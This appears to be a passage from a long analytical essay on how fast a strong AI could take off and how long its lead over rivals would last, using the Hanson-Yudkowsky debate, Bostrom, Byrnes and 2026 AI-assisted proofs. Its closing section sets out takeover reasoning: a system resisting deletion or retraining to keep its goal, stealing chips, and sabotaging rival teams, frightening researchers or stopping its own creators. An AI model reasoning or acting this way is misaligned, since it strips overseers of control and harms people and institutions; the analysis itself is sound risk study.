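The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems would share improvements. Given the variety of designs in 2008, Yudkowsky thought one system could hardly use what another had learned, let alone changes to the other's code. He therefore expected improvements to stay with the AI that made them. Hanson replied that new technologies begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on one, as cars did after the steam era. Once AI designs had converged, he expected improvements to spread, so that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would speed up together.

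### Whose predictions fared better

Hanson was mostly right about shared parts. Nearly every leading language model uses the Transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Developers adapt each other's open-weight models and train on each other's outputs. Yudkowsky was right about one detail, that separately trained models cannot easily exchange what they have learned internally. Developers still train many new models from scratch.

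Their disagreement about compute matters more to whether the jump would be sudden. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter far more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson thought that AI succeeded mostly because falling hardware costs let people apply old methods with more computing power, and that new designs contributed little. The next decade fitted Hanson's view much better. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, ran on graphics chips that let its makers train a far larger network. Compute for the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020, and most of the gains in performance depended on that growth.

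If ability depends on compute, an AI in a basement cannot become superhuman overnight by thinking about its own code. It has to rent, buy or steal more chips, which takes time and may attract notice.

Events have favoured Yudkowsky on two other questions. Hanson thought highly of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky dismissed it. Hanson also thought that computer emulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely than hand-written AI to arrive first, whereas Yudkowsky expected AI to come first.

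The record on compute should make an assessor doubt claims that hardware will hardly matter, but it is weaker evidence about a method nobody has invented. Yudkowsky's guess about the old desktop was about what a good enough programmer could achieve, and no programmer has been good enough to test it. Byrnes's guess about a single gaming chip is untested for the same reason.

### Effort divided by difficulty

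In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a relation that separates two parts of the dispute:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires.

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100 and receives 10 units of effort a month. Each point of ability takes one unit of effort to add, which is a recalcitrance of 1, so the system gains 10 points in the first month. Suppose it then does its own research, so that the monthly effort is always a tenth of its current ability. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the system gains 11 points in the second month and about 12 in the third, and its ability keeps growing by 10 per cent a month. If recalcitrance rises as fast as effort, the gain stays at 10 points a month (in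 the second month, 11 ÷ 1.1 = 10).

| Time | Ability, recalcitrance constant | Ability, recalcitrance rising with effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 314 | 220 |
| 2 years | 985 | 340 |
| 3 years | 3,091 | 460 |

The system improves itself in both columns, so showing that an AI can do AI research does not prove that it will take off. Even the faster column has no sudden jump. A runaway needs recalcitrance to fall as ability rises. If each doubling of ability halved recalcitrance, and improvement were continuous, ability would in theory become infinite after ten months. In practice some limit, such as the number of chips, would apply first.

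AI Impacts makes a related objection to arguments from self-improvement. Positive feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and long enough to dominate the world, so the existence of a self-improvement loop is not enough reason to expect that this one will.

Bostrom's relation cannot predict a date, because nobody has a unit for optimization power or recalcitrance, and an assessor can choose a recalcitrance that fits any speed. It is more useful for finding out what two people disagree about. Tests of how much AI research AI can already do can provide part of the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting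 harder to measure. The feedback loop of AI improving AI may therefore get stronger before anyone can measure by how much.

### A jump without self-improvement

Byrnes expects a sudden jump even if research effort never increases. According to his *Foom & Doom 1*, people who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs think progress is hard and rapidly getting harder, but that AI systems doing AI research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks progress is hard today because the field is using the wrong paradigm. With the right one, he expects progress to be easy all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence.

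In the example above, this means keeping effort at 10 units a month and cutting recalcitrance from 1 to 0.01. The system then gains 1,000 points in a month, with no additional staff or chips and without doing any of its own research.

Byrnes estimates that a paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to strong AI to producing superintelligence in zero to two years. Zero would mean that a single training run covers the whole distance, perhaps within a week. He bases this estimate on how brain-like systems would learn compared with LLMs. LLMs acquire ability quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks it is unclear how to take them much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in Go. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far past that level took very little more. A brain-like system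 could also be larger and faster than a brain, and its copies could pool what they had learned.

Self-improvement plays a small part in this account. Byrnes accepts that such a system would eventually do excellent AI research, but expects this only to shorten the last part of an already short period. He thinks Yudkowsky overemphasized self-improvement, because an AI that good at research would have become so through a general competence that also makes it good at everything else. By then, the critical part would already be over.

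He also expects outsiders to see very little. A project that needs few chips has no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would gain more from improving the current model than from preparing it for customers. The system might reach superintelligence while they were still testing it. A group with a long lead and good secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would lengthen the takeoff by months at most.

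A weakness of the comparison with AlphaZero is that few kinds of work provide feedback as easily as a game does. AI Impacts also points out that humans did not go far beyond human-level intelligence immediately after reaching it. The usual explanation is that a brain cannot add hardware, whereas an AI could. But the laboratory has 64 chips, and its system would soon need more.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

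Paul Christiano argues that competition makes progress continuous. If an ability is valuable, many people will try to build a system that has it, and they will settle for a version that is slow, expensive or unreliable as long as it is worth having. Such a version is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and the good version is then only a slight improvement on what already exists.

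For the whole economy, this implies the forecast that Byrnes cites as typical of the smooth view, that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which nobody could overlook. On this view, governments and companies would experience several extraordinary years before the most dramatic ones began.

Competition also weakens the argument from size, speed and copying. If these are easy ways to gain ability, developers can use them to make up for their systems' weaknesses before the systems reach human level. By the time a system matches people, its developers will have used up the easy gains, leaving little to produce a sudden rise.

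Byrnes replies that this cannot be true of every ingredient at once. Smooth progress would require a bottleneck, and people who expect smooth progress should be able to name it. The bottleneck would have to allow the new paradigm to do impressive things that were clearly on the way to strong AI, yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes cannot think of anything that fits. If researchers did get stuck on a detail, he expects they could look up the brain's solution in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

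It is reasonable to ask what the bottleneck would be, but failing to find one is not strong evidence that none exists. Two candidates have already come up in the discussion of the resources needed. A crude first version might need a thousand times more compute than a refined one, and a system that has to learn from customers or cell cultures must wait for customers to respond or cells to grow. Either could slow a group down after its method had begun to work.

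Christiano's argument depends on many people searching in the right place. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable, but he gives a few examples of things people could have invented years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. A new learning method could be another, because most of the field's money goes into language models.

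The success of LLMs may even make a new approach more likely to go unnoticed. LLMs can already do a great deal, and a new method will struggle to attract money or attention until it does something they cannot. A program that held a halting conversation on any subject would have made the news in 1990, but in 2026 it would look like a student project, even if it had learned to talk in an entirely new way. As Christiano's argument implies, a worse version of the laboratory's system might well exist, but outsiders might have no reason to examine it closely.

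### Jumps measured in years

A few examples cannot show how common jumps are, so AI Impacts set out to count them. It takes a measure of performance, extends the past trend, and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate a single advance delivered. If a score had been rising by 50 points a year and a new program suddenly added 250, the discontinuity would be five years. Something similar happened in computer chess in 2007, when a rating list of chess programs jumped by a little over five years of earlier progress.

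Sudden jumps equal to more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate appear to be rare on measures that people care about. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. It excluded the trivial jumps that occur whenever something first exists, such as when the first scooter of a given make is built.

Given this low base rate, AI Impacts was not convinced by any argument for expecting a large discontinuity near strong AI, though it considered the question open. One such argument is that intelligence is a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts answered that people have invented many simple things but large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity alone is not enough reason to expect one. The argument would be stronger if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions. Byrnes tries to show this by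 reasoning about the genome and the cortex.

We can't use these five cases to estimate the probability of such a jump at the laboratory without knowing how many technologies and years the search covered. Measuring a jump in years of progress can also understate its importance when progress is already fast. In early 2026 no language model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and by November one had helped to prove the most famous one. A one-year jump from that trend would fall far short of the ten-year mark, but it could put a system well beyond anything its rivals had.

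### The Riemann hypothesis

If a far better paradigm exists, somebody should arguably have found it by now. Byrnes responded with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had failed to prove it despite a $1 million prize, but Byrnes thought the proof might still turn out to be simple.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's AI, Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, but no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent checkers accepted it, and two separate tools confirmed that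 it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

The proof was correct but almost impossible to understand. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. The argument grew out of a method that had settled an analogous problem. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A prose version of the proof ran to 60,000 pages. Alpöge first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages but later admitted that this was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

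Within five days, the proof's Lean code had shrunk from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to miho's report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) offered a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on other people's simplification and explanation of the proof. It does not derive one arithmetic bound, so it is not yet a complete short proof.

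So far this supports Byrnes's analogy fairly well. The problem was solved after 167 years, and most of the first solution turned out to be unnecessary. But that solution was enormous, and if a new learning method also started out much larger than necessary, a group with 64 chips might be unable to run it, and only people with far more compute would be able to simplify it.

The discoverer's identity fits the basement story less well. Alpöge works for one of the best-funded AI companies in the world, and his timeline for the proof covers only six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Byrnes had considered the objection that companies would surely have solved the problem if they had put billions into it, and answered that they might have, but not necessarily. The problem was solved once an AI company had a strong enough system to work on it, roughly as Christiano's picture of well-supplied searchers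 would suggest. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a possible exception, a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, one person with almost no resources also found a proof, though it took him more than a decade.

The proof came as a surprise. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a new related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also cites a panel of expert forecasters who gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem, one of a small set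 with million-dollar prizes, would be solved by the end of the year.

Yet the ability behind the proof had been growing in public for six months. OpenAI's systems resolved a fairly well-known geometrical conjecture in May and the Navier-Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September. In October the company released 706 significant results at once. A proof is either complete or incomplete, so a steady rise in the ability to find proofs will look like a series of sudden solutions, and the same is true of any other pass-or-fail milestone. If the laboratory's system passes expert level in one field after another within a month, its underlying ability might have risen smoothly for much longer, and its makers would know this only if they had measured it.

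### Research tools or researchers

Byrnes, who doubts that LLMs will discover the new paradigm, predicted that they would remain useful aids in the same category as Google, the preprint server arXiv and the programming library PyTorch. That prediction has failed in mathematics, where LLMs, unlike PyTorch, have been credited with the decisive idea in a proof. There is also evidence from theoretical physics, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the same model "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and he still finds areas of such work where the model falls well behind people.

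Models do less well on ordinary research work. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its own staff do. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees on any task. Against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

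These results are compatible with the mathematical ones. Lean checks immediately whether a step is valid, so an AI can try a huge number of steps without accepting a wrong one. Alpöge also supplied the problem and an analogy to start from. Epoch's tasks require judgement about what is worth doing and whether the result is good, which no program can check. The search for a new paradigm needs both kinds of skill. An LLM might come up with the right learning rule among a thousand others and then fail to recognise which one is worth testing on the available chips.

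The weakness may not last. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65 per cent, and that AI had failed every task in a smaller trial in February. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points in a month.

Byrnes has said he is not sure he would care if LLMs found the new paradigm, because his concern is what happens afterwards. But whether LLMs find it matters a lot for this scenario. If finding the paradigm takes many capable agents, the companies that can run the most of them have the best chance of finding it first. The jump might still be sudden, but it would be more likely to happen inside a large company than in a twelve-person laboratory.

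### A newcomer among strong public systems

How much advantage a jump in ability gives a laboratory depends on what others already have. To use invented numbers, suppose that the best human experts score 100 on some scale of general ability and the laboratory's system scores 120. That system would be 24 times as able as the best existing AI if the latter scored 5, as it might have in 2010, but only a third better if it scored 90. A system that would have transformed the world at the time of the original debate might therefore be only an impressive competitor in 2026.

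The leading public systems are also close to one another in ability. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Google had a model at 166 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Fable 5.2 reached 174, which was above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A newcomer would therefore face several strong systems run by different companies, and disabling one would leave the others.

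AI Impacts illustrates the effect of replacement with an audio player. Anyone can copy a new player onto millions of machines, but each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good, so the world changes little. Copying software amplifies a jump in ability that exists for some other reason. In the past, human-level AI would have spread to hardware whose existing uses were far less valuable. In 2026 much of the best hardware already runs strong AI, and anyone who wanted it for a new system would have to persuade its owners to give it up or steal it.

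The number of AI systems matters as well as their quality. If a human-speed copy of the laboratory's system needs between a tenth of a training chip and a whole one, as the estimates based on the brain suggest, 64 chips can run between 64 and 640 copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion for the number of AI agents that could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That would be about three million agents for every copy, even with 640 copies. The agents are weaker and do not work together, but a few hundred copies would need to be much better than them, or get many more chips, to make up for being outnumbered.

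Byrnes approaches this question using Christiano and Yudkowsky's term "free energy", which means opportunities for gaining power that nobody has yet exploited, such as unsecured chips or profitable trades. Existing AI systems use up some of this when they find and fix software flaws or bid up the price of computing time. Christiano hoped that well-behaved systems would leave too little for a hostile one to gain much power.

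Byrnes doubts that weaker AIs could use up the free energy, meaning the unexploited opportunities, before a superintelligence arrived. A superintelligence may find many opportunities in a market where a person or a mediocre AI would find none. He imagines AIs of modest ability spreading around the world for five years, and concludes that a far stronger system could still outbid or crush them all when it arrived. He thinks adding more steps between weak and strong AI would not prevent this if one of the steps was still large enough.

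He is right that public AI offers limited protection against a very large jump. In the invented example, a newcomer that scored 1,000 would still be eleven times as able as the best existing system. But it would start on 64 chips, and most other useful hardware would already belong to someone and cost money to use. Existing systems would also help only if somebody used them for defence, and nobody would be defending against a laboratory they had never heard of. The twelve could even run some of the same agents themselves.

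## How soon would a second system follow?

A new system on 64 chips needs time to earn money, rent more chips and find out what other people are doing. The lead time determines how much of this it can do before it has an equal. If the lead were eight hours, a rival would exist before the twelve had finished checking their results. If it were ten years, the system could get rich through ordinary trade, and the possibility of a rival would give it little reason to take risks. The system would have to act on its own estimate of the lead, which could be badly wrong.

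### A thousand teams in one year

The best-known figure comes from Turchin and Denkenberger in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. They suppose that 1,000 teams will succeed at random times within one year, and put the median time between the first success and the second at around eight hours.

If n teams finish independently, and each is equally likely to finish at any moment of the year, their finishing times divide the year into n + 1 pieces, including the stretches before the first finish and after the last. By symmetry, each piece has an average length of 1/(n + 1) of a year, including the gap between the first and second finishes. For 1,000 teams, this is 1/1,001 of a year, or about 8.8 hours.

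The median gap is a little shorter. By the same symmetry, the gap between the first two finishes has the same distribution as the wait for the first finish. That wait is longer than a fraction g of the year only if all n teams finish after g, which has probability (1 − g)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives a median of 1 − 2^(−1/n) of the year, or 6.1 hours for 1,000 teams. The eight-hour figure is therefore closer to the mean than to the median, but the assumptions are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

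The number of teams matters much more. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves say that most of the world's AI teams are pursuing narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. The average lead rises to 33 days if there are ten serious teams, and to three months if there are three.

### The thin tail

An even spread assumes that teams are as likely to finish on the first day of the year as in the middle of it, which puts many teams close behind the first. If finishing times instead follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation (1/√12 of a year, or about 105 days), a team still finishes about every six hours in the busiest period. But the first of the 1,000 teams finishes about eleven months before that period, in the thin tail of the curve, and the second follows about a month later.

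| Number of teams | Even spread, mean lead | Even spread, median lead | Bell curve, mean lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 days | 75 days | 89 days |
| 10 | 33 days | 24 days | 57 days |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 6.1 hours | 30 days |

Going from three teams to 1,000 cuts the average lead about 250-fold on the even spread but only threefold on the bell curve. The eight-hour figure therefore depends mostly on the shape of the distribution, for which Turchin and Denkenberger give no evidence.

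It is not obvious which shape is better for the distribution of finishing times. If each team has to complete many separate steps, lucky breaks and delays will partly cancel, and finishing times will look more like a bell curve. If every team is waiting for the same thing, such as a cheaper chip, many may finish soon after it arrives, and the first two would then be close together.

Every figure in the table also grows in proportion to the period over which the teams finish. If the teams were spread over ten years, the average lead would be two and a half years with three teams and three and a half days with 1,000 evenly spread teams. An assessor can easily confuse this period with their own uncertainty about when strong AI will arrive. The advance that makes strong AI possible might come at any time between 2030 and 2050, but if ten teams then need between zero and twelve months to use it,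 the average lead is still 33 days.

### What ties the teams together

Real teams are not independent. They read the same papers, and a company's staff often come from its competitors, as Mirendil's did. A paper that brings one team closer to success also helps the other teams that read it.

Secrets also get out. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, notes that competitors can work out a leader's research methods from leaked fragments, without stealing the result itself. Wu gives the atomic bomb as an example of a slow advantage. Hahn and Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 but did not gain control of the world. Although the American project was one of the most closely guarded in history, spies inside it helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb only four years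 later, in August 1949.

Imitators can benefit even if the method does not leak. Any group that heard a credible rumour that twelve people had succeeded with 64 chips would learn that a cheap method exists, perhaps the most valuable fact about it.

Turchin and Denkenberger add that a second team that hears about the first may let its own system start improving itself before it is ready. Suppose the second of ten teams would have finished 33 days after the first, but it hears the news after a week and launches at once. The first team's lead falls from 33 days to seven, and the second system is probably less safe than it would have been.

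The first system's emergence can also delay the second. The first group might hire a rival's best people or rent the chips the rival needed, and a frightened government might shut down every other project.

Turchin and Denkenberger cite the telephone as a historical case. They say that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patents within two hours of each other on 7 March 1876, but that is the date the US Patent Office granted Bell's patent. Both men's papers reached the office on 14 February, and Gray's was a caveat, a notice that he intended to apply later. The filings still coincided, which Turchin and Denkenberger attribute to a tight race in which some information passed between the competitors. A long court fight followed.

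They also mention Luna 15, a Soviet probe sent to bring back lunar soil before the Americans could. They say it tried to land three days before Apollo 11, but it launched three days before Apollo 11 did. It crashed on 21 July 1969, about two hours before the American astronauts left the surface. Both sides knew the goal and could watch each other's launches.

These cases show that close finishes happen, but not how often, because people are more likely to remember a close finish. They remember Bell and Gray for filing on the same day, but rarely tell the story of an inventor whose nearest rival was nine years behind.

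### Two close finishes in 2026

AI companies supplied two further cases in the autumn of 2026, both in the theory of computation. The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Szeider confirms the date in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Anthropic published its own refutation at 05:12 Universal Time on 27 October, which was still the evening of the 26th in California.

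These dates put OpenAI first by less than two days, but the models may have found the result in a different order. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Anthropic had therefore held the result for ten days when OpenAI announced its own. The paper describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, so its model found the algorithm at most nine days after Claude, and may have found it first.

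Imitators needed even less time. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 28 October 2026, already linked to follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Both aimed for simplicity and proved somewhat weaker results than the original.

The second case was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. They have the same formula, except that some terms of the determinant have a minus sign. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

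Two proofs of a conjecture that had stood for 47 years came out 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. Anthropic's appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub at 05:43 Beijing time on 24 November, and OpenAI's at 09:30, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Both times fell on 23 November in the United States. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, links to both papers and also puts them on the same day.

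If two independent teams had each been equally likely to finish in any hour of those 47 years, they would have had about a one in 54,000 chance of finishing that close together. The obvious explanation is that both companies' models had recently become strong enough to solve the problem. How long a problem has been open is therefore a poor guide to the time between its first two solutions, because one improvement in everybody's tools can enable them all to solve it at around the same time.

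It seems more likely that OpenAI already had a proof and released it on seeing Anthropic's than that it copied Anthropic's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar, with a compression step followed by diagonalisation, one of the oldest methods of proof in the field. But Anthropic proved that the permanent requires at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, while OpenAI proved a weaker bound of exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). The proofs also differ at some key steps, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. OpenAI's came with 440,000 lines of machine-checkable code, which would have been hard to produce in under four hours.

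If so, the 3 hours and 47 minutes measure how fast a company reacts to a competitor, and either discovery could have come first by days or weeks. This resembles the early launch that Turchin and Denkenberger describe, except that publishing a proof early carries little danger.

### A private idea

The laboratory of twelve lacks most of the conditions that led these companies to the same result at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic were running similar models on famous problems that anyone could look up. By Fortnow's count in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), one OpenAI release in October settled 372 major open problems, under 10 per cent of those the company had tried, so it had tried more than 3,700. Two companies working through the same published problems on this scale will sometimes solve the same one almost simultaneously.

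No published list includes the laboratory's idea, and other groups are not working on it, so they are not just a few weeks behind. The length of the lead then depends on how often somebody has the idea, which is better described as a rate of discovery than as a competition between groups.

Suppose each of the thousand small groups imagined earlier has one chance in 10,000 per year of finding this method. After the twelve succeed, the average wait for a second discovery is then ten years. If word gets out and the other groups become a hundred times more likely to find it, the average wait drops to 36 days. These numbers are invented, but they show why secrecy could matter more to the length of the lead than the number of competitors does.

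The success of the twelve is some evidence about the rate. If they combined two papers published last spring, other people have read the same papers and may soon have the same idea. If they needed a decade of private experiments, a second group may be far behind. Their own account of how they found the method is probably the best evidence about their lead, but outsiders do not have it.

Finding a learning method also differs from proving a theorem because a second group that finds the method still has to train a system. For a large company, training might not take long. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 27,000 times as many chips as the laboratory. If the work could be divided perfectly, one per cent of those chips could repeat a month of the laboratory's computing in under three hours. It would take longer in practice because engineers would have to adapt the method to a large cluster.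 Even so, the laboratory's lead over a large company is mostly the time the company takes to learn of the idea or have it independently.

### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

Turchin and Denkenberger contrast two views on whether a second system would catch up with the first or arrive too late to matter. Bostrom expects the gap between them to grow, because he thinks recalcitrance, the effort that each further improvement requires, will fall. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, in which case the gap would shrink.

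We can compare the two views by giving two systems the same growth curve and starting the second a month after the first. As in the earlier example, both begin with an ability of 100 and initially gain about 10 points a month. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling of ability, ability after t months is 1,000 ÷ (10 − t). With steady growth, ability rises by 10 per cent a month. Under the logarithmic law, ability is 100 + 10 ln(1 + t).

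| Months after the first system starts | Leader's advantage, falling recalcitrance | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 100% | 10% | 0.9% |

The follower is exactly one month behind in all three columns, but the advantage this gives the leader differs. On Bostrom's view, a lead of a few weeks could become decisive if the leader survived long enough, whereas on Yampolskiy's the same lead would soon give almost no advantage. The curves don't show whether a 20 per cent advantage would be enough to overpower a rival.

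Wu summarises Bostrom's other reasons to expect a lasting lead. Human organisations leak because their members have interests of their own, but the parts of an AI system could share one goal and keep its secrets. Even a competitor that saw everything the leader did would need time to change its approach, perhaps as much as it would need to start from scratch. Wu replies that competitors may never need the leader's secret, because they can make their own breakthroughs. The leader might also get stuck at a bottleneck while the others caught up. Finally, a rival needs less to resist the leader than the leader needs to dominate the rival.

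Wu's point about a bottleneck applies strongly to the laboratory, whose system would soon reach the limits of its 64 chips. The table assumes both systems grow under the same conditions, but a follower with a large company's chips would grow much faster and could overtake the leader even if recalcitrance were falling.

### Rivals that nobody can see

The laboratory's system could learn a lot about possible rivals without breaking into anything. It could read every paper near its own method to see who had come close, and follow job advertisements, funding announcements and published code. The twelve could also test how easy the idea is to find by giving existing AI agents the published literature, leaving out their own discovery, and counting how often the agents arrived at it. If the agents found it in one attempt out of fifty, a company running thousands of them would probably find the method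 soon after it started looking in the right area.

None of this would reveal a second laboratory as secretive as the first. Wu likewise says that front-runners in general may not know that some of their competitors exist. A cheap method makes this problem worse because more groups can afford to work on it in secret.

Finding no trace of a rival would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the system initially puts the chance of a rival at 50 per cent, and a search would uncover an existing rival 30 per cent of the time. An empty search lowers the chance only to 0.35 ÷ 0.85, or 41 per cent. If the rival is a well-hidden group that a search would find 1 per cent of the time, the chance stays at almost 50 per cent. Large companies are easier to find, but a search could still miss their unpublished results. Until Anthropic published its paper, nobody outside the company could have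 known from public sources that it had the 3-SAT algorithm.

A more active search is risky, because another group could infer from questions about an obscure learning method that the method is worth investigating. The system also could not be sure that it was the first. Another group might have succeeded a month earlier and kept quiet, and nothing the system could observe from inside the laboratory would show this.

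## Why a new system might see possible rivals as a threat

The laboratory's system would have a reason to treat a hidden rival as a threat only if the rival could keep it from achieving a goal. Nobody outside the laboratory knows what the system's goals are. According to the standard argument, this matters less than it seems, because systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

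Writers on AI call survival and gaining resources instrumental goals because they help with almost any final goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called them drives, meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in tax returns, for example, without any drive to do so, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other aims.

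### What each step assumes

Suppose the laboratory's system has the final goal of proving as many theorems as possible over the next century. It cannot prove anything in 2080 if somebody deletes it in 2027, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. This assumes that the goal concerns the future and that the system expects to be able to help achieve it then.

The system also has a reason to keep its present goal. If the twelve retrained it to write advertising, the software would survive but the theorems would not get proved. This argument assumes that the system judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software, because software can copy itself and so does not need to protect any particular copy.

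A system has reason to acquire more chips or money only if they would still be useful to it and are worth more to it than what it gives up to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would benefit from money for chess books and tutors.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the world into n regions and give an agent the utility

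U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

where each term depends on the final state of one region. If U₂ is constant, the agent does not care what happens in region 2, and its only reason to act there is to gain resources for use elsewhere. They show that if it can do so at no lasting cost, acting there never makes it worse off.

For example, let region 1 be the laboratory and region 2 a university's computing cluster, and suppose the system gets one unit of utility from each chip it runs on. It scores 64 with its own chips and 100 if it steals 36 from the university. If it also valued an undisturbed university at 50 units, it would leave the cluster alone, because 64 + 50 = 114 is more than 100. At 30 units it would steal, because 64 + 30 = 94 is less than 100. The university is therefore safe only if the system values leaving it undisturbed at more than the 36 units it would gain by stealing. Benson-Tilsen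 and Soares conclude that such agents trade only while trade gains them more than force would. But their agent knows in advance how every region will respond. The laboratory's system would have to allow for the chance that the university noticed the theft and called the police.

These steps make another AI an enemy only if it could undo what the first system achieves or take what it needs. A second laboratory's protein-design system, for example, might want the same chips, and if it were strong enough it might delete or retrain the theorem prover. Stopping the rival must also do less damage to the first system's goals than living with the danger. Bostrom concludes that in many situations an agent would have a reason to eliminate potential threats if it could. But he adds that when a superintelligence does not know whether others like it exist, its reasons depend on strategic considerations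 that he thought nobody yet fully understood. The theorem prover would be in much the same position.

### Five kinds of opponent

Turchin and Denkenberger apply the argument to systems whose goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth. They expect such a system to face five kinds of opponent:

1. Its owners or creators can switch it off. At the laboratory, this means the twelve.
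2. States hold most of the world's power. They would regard the disarming of their nuclear weapons as an act of war, even if nobody got hurt.
3. Other teams may build AIs of their own. The system might erase their hard drives, insert errors in their code, or make late-night calls to frighten their researchers. It would also have to stop its own creators from starting a second copy with different goals.
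4. Other AIs may already exist.
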